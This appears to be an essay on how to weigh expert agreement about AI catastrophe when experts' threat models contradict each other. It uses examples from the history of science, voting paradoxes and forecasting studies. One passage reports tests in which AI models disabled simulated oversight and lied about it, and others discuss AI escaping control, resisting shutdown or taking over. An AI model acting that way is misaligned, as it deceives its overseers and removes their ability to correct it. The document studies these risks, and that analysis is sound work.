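Sometimes people have good evidence that something happened but don't agree until much later about how. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and both continents have fossils of the same small freshwater reptile, *Mesosaurus*. But Wegener had no good explanation of what had moved them. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides, which the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed were far too weak.

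Many geologists rejected continental drift for decades, partly for this reason. They were right about the forces but wrong to conclude that the continents had not moved. In the 1960s, magnetic patterns in sea-floor rock persuaded most of them that new crust forms at ocean ridges and spreads outwards. They could accept this while still arguing about what drove the movement.

Ana and Ben's disagreement matters more than the disagreement about mechanisms did in the fossil case. The fossils were traces of a separation that had already happened, and they would have remained evidence of it even if every proposed mechanism had failed. A future catastrophe has left no traces, so if every route to it turned out to be blocked, the listener would have only general considerations, such as the comparison between humans and other animals. These would be weak evidence for an event with no remaining way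 to happen.

The history of drift is a better guide to what AI systems already do. Engineers can record that a system acted against its makers' intentions without agreeing on why, and the record will still hold if any particular explanation turns out to be wrong.

### What evidence about today's AI can support

Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests that provide such a record. In these tests, AI models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

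These tests support one of Ana's premises, that an AI system can act against its makers' wishes and mislead them about it. They are weaker evidence for the rest of her threat model, in which a system with goals of its own gathers power in the real world. The models in the tests were pursuing a goal that people had given them, with instructions to achieve it "at all costs", and the oversight they disabled was simulated.

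Evidence for Ben's premise that people will use AI to do harm would have similar limits. Suppose investigators find that criminals are using AI to break into computer systems, but ordinary security precautions still stop most of the attacks. This would confirm the premise but leave most of his threat model untested, because the dictator in it would need an advantage that ordinary precautions could not remove.

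| Premise | What would support it | What a catastrophe would also require |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems sometimes act against their makers' wishes | Laboratory tests in which models disable simulated oversight | Lasting goals that conflict with human interests, and enough power to defeat opposition |
| People deliberately use AI to do harm | Criminals using AI to break into computer systems | A way to kill or dominate people on a vast scale |
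| AI can help to break into computer systems | The same break-ins | Much greater abilities, and a failure by everyone else to respond |

Evidence for the last premise supports both Ana's and Ben's threat models, but it can raise the risk only by a limited amount. If a route to catastrophe requires a premise, learning that the premise is true divides the route's probability by the probability the listener had given the premise. Suppose she gave Ana's route a 5% chance and was already 80% sure that AI systems would sometimes act against their makers' wishes. Proof of that premise would raise the route's probability to 5% / 0.8, or 6.25%. If she gave Ben's route a 5% chance and was 90% sure that criminals would make heavy use of AI, proof that they would do so would raise the route's probability to about 5.6%.

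Evidence for a less expected step would raise the probability of Ana's route much more. Suppose her route also requires an AI system to escape its developer's control and resist determined efforts to shut it down, and the listener gives this a 10% chance of ever happening. If the listener then saw this happen, the same rule would raise the probability of Ana's route from 5% to 50%.

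## What agreement is worth when the reasons contradict each other

If an AI system escaped its developer's control, Ana's route to catastrophe would become much more likely, but Ben's would become less likely, because his dictator needs systems that obey. Their reasons therefore conflict, unlike those of two people with unrelated worries. Anyone who hears them reach the same conclusion has to decide whether this conflict makes their agreement count for less.

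### Different reasons and incompatible ones

Two reasons are incompatible if the truth of one rules out the other, but reasons can also differ and both be true. For example, one researcher may fear AI because engineers train it badly, and another because rival states are rushing to build it. Evidence for either reason doesn't refute the other.

For example, some researchers expect very capable AI to arrive suddenly, and others expect it to arrive gradually. Both groups can be right that catastrophe is coming, but at least one is arguing from a false premise, so their arguments can't both be sound.

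Arguments that contradict each other can still both add to a listener's estimate of the risk. Suppose she gives a sudden jump a 40% chance and gradual progress 60%, and thinks catastrophe would follow in 30% of the futures with a jump and 10% of the gradual ones. Her total is 12% + 6% = 18%, and she can add the two figures because no future contains both scenarios. But a higher probability for one scenario means a lower probability for the other. If new evidence raises the chance of a jump to 70%, the risk from a jump rises to 21% and the risk from gradual progress falls to 3%.

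People who hold incompatible views also tend to raise objections to each other's views. Those who expect a jump often say that slow progress would let people notice and correct mistakes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) develops a related objection to two gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's. In both scenarios, feedback between AI and society only ever makes matters worse. Jedlička thinks people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and resist, which could slow or reverse the process.

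Suppose the listener finds both sides' criticisms convincing. She lowers the chance of a jump to 10% and the chance of catastrophe under gradual progress to 2%. Her estimate of the total risk falls from 18% to 4.8%. However, Jedlička doesn't conclude that gradual progress is safe, and suggests that the worst disruption might come from social conflict over AI that people merely expect to arrive.

Ana and Ben's dispute about whether engineers can make AI obedient has the same form. But each could make a weaker claim that the other can accept: if engineers fail, AI will probably take over, and if they succeed, somebody will probably use it to dominate everyone else. Engineers will either succeed or fail, so anyone who accepts both claims should expect a catastrophe even without settling the dispute. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma of this kind, but they think it may be avoidable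 because some safety methods could in principle make AI less likely to rebel without making it more useful to a dictator.

Some contradictions also disappear once people say when they expect things to happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first AGI might be safe enough while a later, more powerful system is not. Ben could then be right about the 2030s and Ana about the 2040s, provided humanity survives the 2030s.

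### The bridge and the duel

Economists have studied a similar problem in group decisions. The Pareto principle holds that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, the society should prefer it too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objects that the principle ignores people's reasons, and he calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but not the reasons for it.

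Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions, separated by a river from a rich neighbour that is modernising fast. Some people in the poor country want a bridge because they expect foreign goods and ideas to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life, and want the bridge for a little more convenience because they expect too little traffic to threaten their traditions. Mongin thinks an international organisation should not treat this unanimous support as a case for funding the bridge. The organisation might still decide to build it, but only by working out which group is right.

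Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a starker example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death, though either could back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. If *p* is the first man's chance of winning, the duel is worth this much to him:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5

He will fight only if he puts *p* above five-sixths, or about 83%, and the second man only if he puts it below one-sixth. They can agree to fight because each gives himself at least an 85% chance of winning. If both thought the chances were even, each would value the duel at −2 and neither would fight.

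No single value of *p* would make both men want to fight, so at least one of them is badly wrong. Gilboa and his co-authors claim only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel is wrong. They propose that unanimous preferences should bind society only when everyone agrees on the probabilities. They also cite a case from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which every expert prefers one option but the experts' average probabilities and average values favour another.

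The duellists want opposite things, while Ana and Ben both want to avoid catastrophe. But people can also agree on a probability while holding opposite opinions about every step that leads to it. Suppose Ana and Ben each give catastrophe a 40% chance.

| | Chance that engineers fail to make AI obedient | Chance of catastrophe if they fail | Chance of catastrophe if they succeed | Total chance of catastrophe |
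|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Ben | 20% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| Average of their answers at each step | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If the listener thinks that either Ana or Ben is right about everything, with equal chances for each, she should say 40%, as they do. But perhaps Ana understands engineering better and Ben understands better what a disobedient system could do. If knowing who is right about one step doesn't help her judge who is right about the others, her estimate should be 25%, lower than theirs.

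In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler suggest a test for cases like the duel. They argue that incompatible beliefs, unlike differing tastes, suggest that somebody is mistaken, so they ask whether any single set of beliefs could justify the agreed choice for everybody. The duel fails this test. Ana and Ben's conclusion passes a comparable one, because one person could consistently hold beliefs that support it. Anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% whether engineers succeed or fail will arrive at 50% overall, however likely she thinks success is. But Ana and Ben don't hold those beliefs in the table, since each thinks the world would be safe if the other were right about engineering. Their agreement would be much better evidence if each accepted that the other's view of engineering, if correct, would support the other's conclusion.

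### When every route loses the vote

The listener might try to avoid these problems by asking a panel to vote. Suppose the panel is Ana, Ben and a third analyst, Cara, who expects gradual disempowerment. Each of them accepts one route and rejects the other two.

| | Misaligned takeover leads to catastrophe | Misuse leads to catastrophe | Gradual disempowerment leads to catastrophe | Some route leads to catastrophe |
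|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cara | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

The panel rejects every route by two votes to one, yet unanimously expects a catastrophe. If these are the only routes, its answers contradict each other, although each analyst's own answers are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Political theorist Christian List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* describes a legislature in the same position. Its members all want to protect a natural habitat, some for its beauty, some for its religious importance and others for tourism, but a majority rejects each proposed reason.

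A better voting rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that, on connected questions like these, no rule can meet five reasonable demands at once: work for any consistent opinions the members might hold, treat members equally, decide every question by the same method, leave none undecided and never contradict itself.

The dilemma doesn't need a carefully chosen panel either. List shows that it is almost certain in a large group if each member has a modest chance of accepting each reason, independently of the others. With five routes, any chance between about 13% and 50% will produce it. If each researcher has a 20% chance of accepting each route, about 67% will accept at least one, but about 80% will reject any given route. A field with many threat models could easily look like this, and a reporter could truthfully write either that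 most experts expect catastrophe or that most experts reject any given account of how it would happen.

### Voting on routes or on the conclusion

The panel could vote only on the conclusion and leave the reasons private. List gives several arguments for doing this in politics. People often don't need to agree on reasons once they agree on what to do, and trying to agree on them may be hopeless or offensive. An atheist can support protecting a habitat but not declaring it God's creation.

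Alternatively, the panel could vote on each route and derive its conclusion from those votes. Outsiders could then examine the reasons for its decision and hold the panel to them later. A panel that predicts catastrophe but rejects every account of how it would happen cannot tell a government what to prevent.

These arguments are about legitimacy, but the listener wants to know which vote is more likely to be right. List answers this using the Condorcet jury theorem. If each member of a group is more likely than not to judge a question correctly, and they judge independently, a majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. So the group should vote on whichever questions its members can judge better than chance.

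Suppose none of the three routes leads to catastrophe, and each analyst judges each route correctly 70% of the time. Only 30% will wrongly accept any given route, so a large panel voting on each route separately will reject all three. But each analyst has three chances to make a mistake, so about 66% will accept at least one route. If the panel votes on the conclusion instead, the majority will wrongly predict catastrophe.

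The opposite can happen when people can recognise a danger but not its source. Suppose one of three routes leads to catastrophe, and 60% of analysts realise that something is wrong. Half of those pick the right route, and the rest split equally between the other two. Support for the three routes is then 30%, 15% and 15%, so a large panel that takes a majority vote on each route rejects all three, while a vote on the conclusion gives the right answer. List's example is a space shuttle that is safe only if every component works. Most of the experts may judge correctly that it is unsafe, yet no majority agrees on which component is faulty.

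The defense of the robust view depends on AI resembling the shuttle. The comparison helps in one respect, because experts can judge a launch unsafe before anything has gone wrong. But engineers have watched many complicated machines fail, so they know a fault is likely even when they can't find it. Nobody has comparable experience of AI far more capable than people. If Ana expects catastrophe only because she accepts one route to it, she has no separate ability to sense danger, and her agreement with the conclusion adds no evidence beyond her judgment of that route. If she would still be worried after giving up that route, she may have noticed something more general, or she may have the shared mood that critics suspect.

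When any one reason is enough for the conclusion, voting on the conclusion produces more false alarms than voting on the reasons, but misses fewer real dangers. Someone who thinks a missed catastrophe is far worse than a false alarm might sensibly let the panel's vote on the conclusion guide policy. That is a reason to take precautions, but it doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

Votes on routes are also easier to manipulate. If Ana cares mainly about getting the panel to issue a warning, she can vote for all three routes, including the two she rejects. If Ben and Cara do the same, every route passes unanimously, and the panel seems to outsiders to agree on everything.

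### Routes that people overlook and routes they reject

A vote also counts every "no" the same, whether Ana has found a flaw in the argument that misuse is a risk or has never thought about it. That difference matters a lot when the listener combines probabilities.

Suppose one analyst gives misalignment a 10% chance of causing catastrophe and misuse a 0% chance, while another gives misuse 10% and misalignment 0%. Both put the total risk at 10%. If each overlooked the other's route, neither has given any evidence against it, and someone listening to both can use 10% for each route. If each examined the other's route and rejected it, the listener has estimates of 10% and 0% for each route and can average them to get 5%. The table treats the routes as independent.

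| What the two zeros mean | Misalignment | Misuse | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each analyst overlooked the other's route | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| One overlooked the other's route, and one rejected it | 10% for the overlooked route | 5% for the rejected route | 14.5% |
| Each analyst rejected the other's route | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |

The row with one of each covers the case where the analyst who fears misuse had overlooked misalignment. The combined figure would be the same if the analyst who fears misalignment had overlooked misuse instead. If the two routes can't occur together, for example because one needs obedient AI and the other needs disobedient AI, the totals are 20%, 15% and 10%.

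So the same pair of answers can justify nearly doubling the estimate or leaving it almost unchanged. Averaging the two totals would give 10% in every case, which is too low if the analysts overlooked anything.

Both ends of this range rest on assumptions that may fail. An analyst who overlooked a route might reject it after hearing it, so 19% may be too high. And the average gives equal weight to someone who accepts an argument and someone who rejects it. The listener should use zero for that route if the person who rejects it has found a fatal error, but stay near 10% if that person has misunderstood it.

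People talking about AI often give one line of reasoning for a conclusion and don't mention others. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract arguments about AI's risks from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Only 118 of the guests' 1,943 conclusions, or 6.1%, had more than one chain of reasoning behind them. Loss of control was the main theme among the pessimistic arguments about existential risk. Twelve speakers gave the most common version, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans.

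This doesn't show that most guests believe in only one threat model. Many of the conclusions concerned narrower matters than catastrophe, such as jobs, and guests usually answer what the host asks. But it does mean that a guest who warns about misalignment and never mentions misuse probably hasn't rejected misuse as a threat. Koçak and colleagues could often recover unstated premises by assuming that each argument was meant to be coherent. An opinion about misuse is harder to recover this way, because an argument about misalignment can be coherent without one.

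Someone can also give a threat model a low probability because their own view contradicts its premise, even if they accept the rest of the argument. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that engineers will fail to make AI obedient, but agrees with Ben that obedient AI would lead to catastrophe half the time. She will give catastrophe from misuse only a 5% chance, because she sees only a 10% chance of obedient AI. The listener might think she nearly rejects Ben's argument, when she agrees with him about what would happen if AI were obedient.

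### Agreement on reasons as well as the conclusion

Analysts who agree on their reasons can produce a combined risk estimate barely higher than analysts whose reasons contradict each other. Suppose the second analyst adopts the first's view, so that both give misalignment 10% and misuse 0%. Averaging their estimates now gives a total of 10%, compared with 9.75% when each rejected the other's route and 19% when each had overlooked it.

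The average leaves out the benefit of having a second person check the argument. Suppose the listener started at 10% because she thought the argument for misalignment was equally likely to be sound or fatally flawed, with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is sound and none if it is flawed. Suppose also that a careful reader would notice a fatal flaw 60% of the time and would always accept a sound argument. When such a reader accepts the argument, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to 71%, and the risk from misalignment rises from 10% to about 14%.

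Agreement on reasons is therefore better evidence for a particular route to catastrophe than agreement on the conclusion alone. But it can be weaker evidence that some catastrophe is coming than two good arguments for different routes that nobody has rejected. The strongest evidence would come from two analysts who had each studied both routes and found both dangerous, because they would have checked each other's arguments and the conclusion would not depend on a single argument.

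Even people who agree on a probability for the same kind of reason can mislead an observer. Mongin gives an example with an urn in which only a few of the balls are white. Suppose 10% are. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two. Before the draws, the chance is 82%. Someone who draws a white ball will lower it to 10%, because the number is then even only if the other person also draws one. If both draw white balls, they will agree on 10% although the number is even.

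If both say 10%, the observer can work out that both must have drawn white balls, so she should be certain that the number is two rather than accept their 10%. Both people reasoned correctly from what they had seen and agreed that the event was improbable, but it had happened. If they had told each other their answers, both would have changed their minds.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar problem for the rule that society should follow unanimous preferences when everyone agrees on the probabilities. The rule can commit society to a choice that all its members would reject if they pooled what they privately knew.

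Ana and Ben may have private information too. Suppose Ana has learned that a leading company's systems secretly disobey their operators, and Ben has learned that a would-be dictator is relying on those same systems. If they told each other, Ben would realise that the coup he fears may well fail, while Ana would have no reason to be less worried. The listener couldn't learn this from their matching percentages. She should give their agreement more weight if they still agree after such a conversation, but she can then no longer treat their views as independent.

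## Whether the people who agree reached their views separately

Ana and Ben's views could have stopped being independent years before they spoke to each other, for example if both had read the same book. That matters to a listener who can't judge their arguments and has to treat their agreement as testimony.

Suppose the listener hears ten people predict catastrophe. If each of them worked it out alone, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 2, the ten together have a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises her estimate from 10% to 99%. If all ten instead got the idea from one book and believed it without question, their reports count as one, as Ana's and Ben's did when he merely repeated her. The listener's estimate then rises only to 18%, however many of the book's readers she meets.

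The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, discusses Alvin Goldman's example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. By Goldman's test, their agreement adds no evidence for a claim, because they would agree whether or not it was true. Someone who checks the guru's reasoning might have found a mistake, so her agreement adds some evidence even though the idea was his.

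How much she adds depends on the argument. In the earlier example, a careful reader's acceptance of the argument for misalignment raised the risk from 10% to 14%. A second such reader who checks the argument separately raises it to 17%, and ten raise it to almost 20%. More readers can't raise it above 20%, because even a sound version of the argument supports only that much. If all ten have the same training and would overlook the same flaw, they count as one reader and the estimate stays at 14%.

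Miller thinks Goldman's test undervalues groups whose members rely on one another. Scientists who divide up a problem and criticise each other's results often do better than any of them would alone, although nobody forms a separate opinion about the whole. So the listener should ask whether anyone in the group would have noticed a mistake and said so, rather than dismiss the group merely because its members talk to each other.

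### How many independent experts a group is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of experts who tend to make the same errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose *n* experts each estimate some quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², which measures how far from the truth they typically are. Each pair of errors has a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if one expert's error tells us nothing about another's and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the error in their average is

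σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of *k* independent experts has an error variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. As *n* grows, *k* approaches 1/ρ, so no number of such experts is worth more than 2 independent ones.

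| Correlation between errors | 2 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.247 | 1.25 |

Two experts whose errors correlate at 0.1 provide as much evidence as ten whose errors correlate at 0.5. Each group is equivalent to about 1.8 experts with independent errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and all ten experts give the same answer, the listener can raise the likelihood ratio for one expert to the power 1.8. With a ratio of 2 for each expert, the combined ratio is about 3.5, which raises her estimate from 10% to 28%. If the ten experts' errors were independent, her estimate would rise to 99%.

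Experts can make the same mistakes because they tend to have similar training, see the same data, use the same methods and read each other's work. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) treats each expert's opinion as a weighted average of several pieces of information, and finds that the correlation between those pieces has the largest effect on how strongly the opinions correlate. Suppose Ana goes only by how fast AI is improving and Ben only by how recklessly companies compete, and these two signs correlate at 0.7. If neither makes random errors, their opinions will also correlate at 0.7, even though they use different evidence. If each gives their own sign two-thirds of the weight and the other's sign one-third, the correlation rises to 0.96.

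Real experts' forecasts often correlate strongly. In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its number of advertising pages, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies of sports, economics and medicine have found correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. But we can't put these figures directly into the formula. Perfect forecasters would always agree, so a high correlation between forecasts may reflect shared knowledge as well as shared error.

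An outsider can improve a combined forecast more than a better-informed insider can. Suppose two experts' forecasts each correlate at 0.5 with the outcome and at 0.8 with each other. Their average then correlates at 0.53 with the outcome, according to a formula of Hogarth's that Broomell and Budescu quote. Replacing one expert with a weaker forecaster, who correlates at 0.4 with the outcome but only 0.2 with the remaining expert, raises this to 0.58.

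Nobody can measure how far errors about AI catastrophe are correlated, because there are no outcomes to compare the estimates with. Agreement itself is not a good substitute for that measurement. Cooke (2025) found in *Wisdom or Madness* that agreement did not predict how well expert panels performed on questions with known answers. Anyone weighing agreement about AI risk therefore has to look at how people came to agree.

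### When consensus is a sign of knowledge

Miller argues that we may infer that a claim is true when knowledge best explains why people agree on it. In 1956 leading geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid serious disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would take over the subject if geneticists seemed divided, and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. They would have appeared united whatever the truth about radiation, so their apparent agreement was not evidence about it.

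Miller gives three conditions for treating a consensus as knowledge, each of which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Social calibration:** people share standards of evidence and agree on what they are agreeing about. A 1994 United Nations conference on population reached a consensus partly by leaving terms such as "family planning" open to different readings.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** varied lines of evidence all seem to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
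- **Social diversity:** people with different backgrounds and interests share the view. If every study that found passive smoking harmless had tobacco money behind it, the money might explain the agreement better than the evidence would.

Diversity makes a shared error less likely but doesn't rule it out, because different biases can favour the same mistake. For about 30 years doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when bacteria were the main cause. Three independent influences favoured the mistake: an eminent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from lifelong antacids than they would from a short course of antibiotics.

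Social calibration is the hardest condition for Ana and Ben to meet. Steve Fuller calls a consensus accidental when each person reaches the same belief for their own reasons, and he objects that those reasons may contradict one another. Miller replies that people can share a theory without interpreting it in the same way. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about the world, but they all use the same equations, and their consensus covers only what the interpretations have in common. Threat models have no shared equations, only a loose statement about very capable AI and the word "catastrophe", which people define differently.

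The case is mixed on Miller's other conditions. The evidence for the threat models is varied, but many of the people who study them belong to a few organisations and read each other's work. If a consensus falls short of Miller's conditions, the listener has to examine people's reasons for herself, because their agreement adds little to those reasons.

### The age of the Earth

Late in the 19th century, scientists used several methods to estimate the Earth's age and got similar answers, nearly all of them far too low. The best known was the work of the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. He assumed that the Earth began as molten rock and had been cooling ever since. Rock gets hotter with depth, and the longer the Earth has been cooling, the more gradual this rise should be. His calculation amounts to

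age = T² / (π × κ × G²)

where *T* is the initial temperature, *G* is how fast temperature rises with depth, and *κ* is how readily heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took *T* to be 3,900 °C and *G* to be 36 °C per kilometre, which with his value for *κ* gives about 100 million years. Uncertainty about the rocks widened the range to between 24 million and 400 million, as American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* explains.

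Geologists estimated the Earth's age by dividing the thickness of the sedimentary rocks by the rate at which sediment builds up. The mathematician George Darwin, Charles Darwin's son, calculated how long the moon would have taken to reach its present orbit. Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, cites a survey of 20 well-known estimates from 1870 to 1900. Only four were above 100 million years, and none was above 250 million. The American geologist Warren Upham was "much impressed" by how well the geological estimates agreed with each other and with Kelvin's. But early in the 20th century, measurements of radioactivity gave ages of a few billion years (*The Age of the Earth in the Twentieth Century*, 2007). The modern figure is about 4.5 billion.

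Kelvin's number had influenced many of the others. For nearly 25 years people cited the geologist Archibald Geikie as an independent authority for the figure of 100 million years, but he had taken it from Kelvin and made no calculation of his own until 1892. James Dwight Dana, another frequently cited authority, had also just endorsed Kelvin's result.

Those who did calculate had a lot of freedom in choosing their assumptions. Samuel Haughton and Alfred Russel Wallace both assumed 177,200 feet of sedimentary rock and an erosion rate of one foot in about 3,000 years, but they differed on where the sediment settled.

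| Calculation | Where the sediment settles | Years to build up one foot | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haughton's data | The whole ocean floor | 8,616 | 1.5 billion years |
| Haughton's published result | The whole ocean floor | 862, after he divided by ten | 153 million years |
| Wallace | A coastal strip about 30 miles wide | 158 | 28 million years |

Haughton gave no reason for dividing by ten, and even denied believing that erosion had once been ten times faster. Burchfield thinks Haughton wanted to make his answer match prevailing opinion. Wallace began by citing Kelvin's limit, then looked for a way to fit evolution within it.

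The physicist Peter Guthrie Tait and the astronomer Simon Newcomb both argued for a much younger Earth, about 10 million years old, but they disagreed rather as Ana and Ben do. Tait relied on the cooling of the Earth and the slowing of its rotation, and thought the sun could have shone for 100 million years or more. Newcomb relied on the sun's limited supply of heat, and thought the Earth's crust might have solidified 1,000 million years ago. Each man's argument allowed an age that the other's ruled out, but for two decades people cited the match between their numbers as proof that both methods worked.

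Kelvin's influence doesn't explain all the agreement, because several separate errors happened to make the Earth look young. In 1899 John Joly introduced a new method, dividing the sodium in the oceans by the amount that rivers add each year, and got 80 to 90 million years. But Osmond Fisher pointed out that very old sediments contain about as much sodium as recent ones, which suggests that the oceans had not been growing steadily saltier. Geologists who measured sediment also went wrong independently of Kelvin, because much of the rock record is missing, as Scientific American's *The Age of the Earth* notes.

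Some scientists did publish much higher figures. T. Mellard Reade opposed Kelvin in the 1870s with estimates of 526 million and then 600 million years. In 1893, after new evidence about the sea floor undermined one of his assumptions, he gave a lower figure of 95 million years for the time since the Cambrian period, and was pleased that it matched Geikie's. John Goodchild argued for at least 1,400 million. The survey of well-known estimates made scientists look more united than they were. None of its 20 estimates was above 250 million years, so it evidently left out Goodchild's figure and Reade's early ones.

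Burchfield concludes that few of the results were wholly independent, but he doesn't accuse the scientists of manipulating their figures. Every calculation needed some number that nobody could measure, and it was reasonable to choose one based on the best opinion available. Most geologists also rejected Kelvin's later cut in his estimate to 20 or 30 million years, so they didn't defer to him on everything.

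Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe has to guess several numbers that nobody can measure, often knowing what respected colleagues think. A listener can ask which numbers the forecaster guessed, and whose estimate they had in mind while guessing. The history is no reason to expect the forecast to be too high, since the scientists who followed Kelvin erred on the side of caution.

### Four people's routes to concern

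Alan Turing's worry about thinking machines came partly from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which people destroy their machines for fear of being replaced. Turing referred to the novel in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, where he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Butler had supplied that conclusion, but Turing's belief that such machines were possible came from his own work on computing. Turing gave no probability of extinction.

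Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, moved from a threat model close to Ben's to one closer to Ana's. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he responded to a reviewer of his earlier work who had imagined a machine that could govern. Wiener thought such a machine was helpless by itself and feared that a group of people would use it to control everyone else. By 1960 Arthur Samuel had written a program that learned to play checkers better than he did. That year, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener warned that a machine might act too fast for anybody to intervene, in which case people would need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

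Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, moved in the same direction. *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 New Yorker article, reported that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and feared that political systems would use it to terrorise people. In 2023 he left Google and warned that AI systems might themselves take control. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but had changed his mind because of recent chatbots and because he had realised that identical digital systems can share what each learns, which brains cannot do. Other people can check these reasons, although someone who suspects a shared mood could point out that Hinton was already pessimistic in 2015, about a different danger.

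In 2019 Yoshua Bengio praised Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which argues that machines with slightly wrong goals could escape human control. But he wrote in a 2023 essay that he became seriously worried only in the winter after ChatGPT appeared, when he realised that human-level AI might arrive much sooner than he had expected. He now fears both misuse and loss of control. He also wrote that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work may be dangerous, so any mood that affected him before 2023 probably made him less worried.

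These four routes are partly connected. Wiener discussed cybernetics with Turing in 1947. Hinton and Bengio have worked in the same small field for decades, and both changed their minds within months of seeing the same generation of chatbots. But people can respond to the same evidence without sharing an error. The chatbots' abilities were real, so the listener should count that evidence once and treat Bengio's reaction mainly as a check on how Hinton interpreted it. Wiener's 1960 argument provides more independent support because it did not depend on chatbots and rested on the difficulty of saying exactly what we want.

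### Informed people who did not become worried

A list of famous people who came to fear AI omits equally knowledgeable people who did not. Samuel, whose checkers program had impressed Wiener, published a refutation within months, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out what its programmers have put into it. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but he puts the chance of extinction at effectively zero.

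How strongly a list of worried people supports the risk can depend on how many people were left off it. Suppose an informed person has a 30% chance of becoming worried if catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it is not, and suppose people make up their minds independently. Each worried person then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by a likelihood ratio of 3, and each unworried person multiplies them by 70/90, or about 0.78. The table shows how strong the combined evidence is when four worried people come from groups of different sizes.

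| Informed people in the group | Worried | Not worried | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 81 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 4 | 26 | 0.12 |

The views of the same four people can therefore be strong evidence for catastrophe or fairly strong evidence against it, depending on how many informed people considered the question, including those who found the case for catastrophe so unconvincing that they never wrote about it. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, since people who worry about AI may avoid working on it, which would leave the field with too many optimists.

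In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran what it called an adversarial collaboration between eleven sceptics and eleven experts who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting contests. Over eight weeks of discussion, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds.

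The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new political and public attention to AI risk after GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different predictions about the next few years don't explain it either, because learning the answer to one of the best questions the groups found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

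The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly. The concerned participants thought of what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and were readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Agreement within each group therefore comes partly from shared assumptions, so eleven people on either side count for less than eleven independent experts. The organisers also chose participants because they disagreed, and found the concerned ones through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The result therefore can't show how opinion divides among experts in general.

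It doesn't give the listener an obvious compromise either. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. If she averages the odds instead, by multiplying them and taking the square root, she gets 1.7%. Which method she chooses matters more than anything the participants learned from each other in eight weeks.

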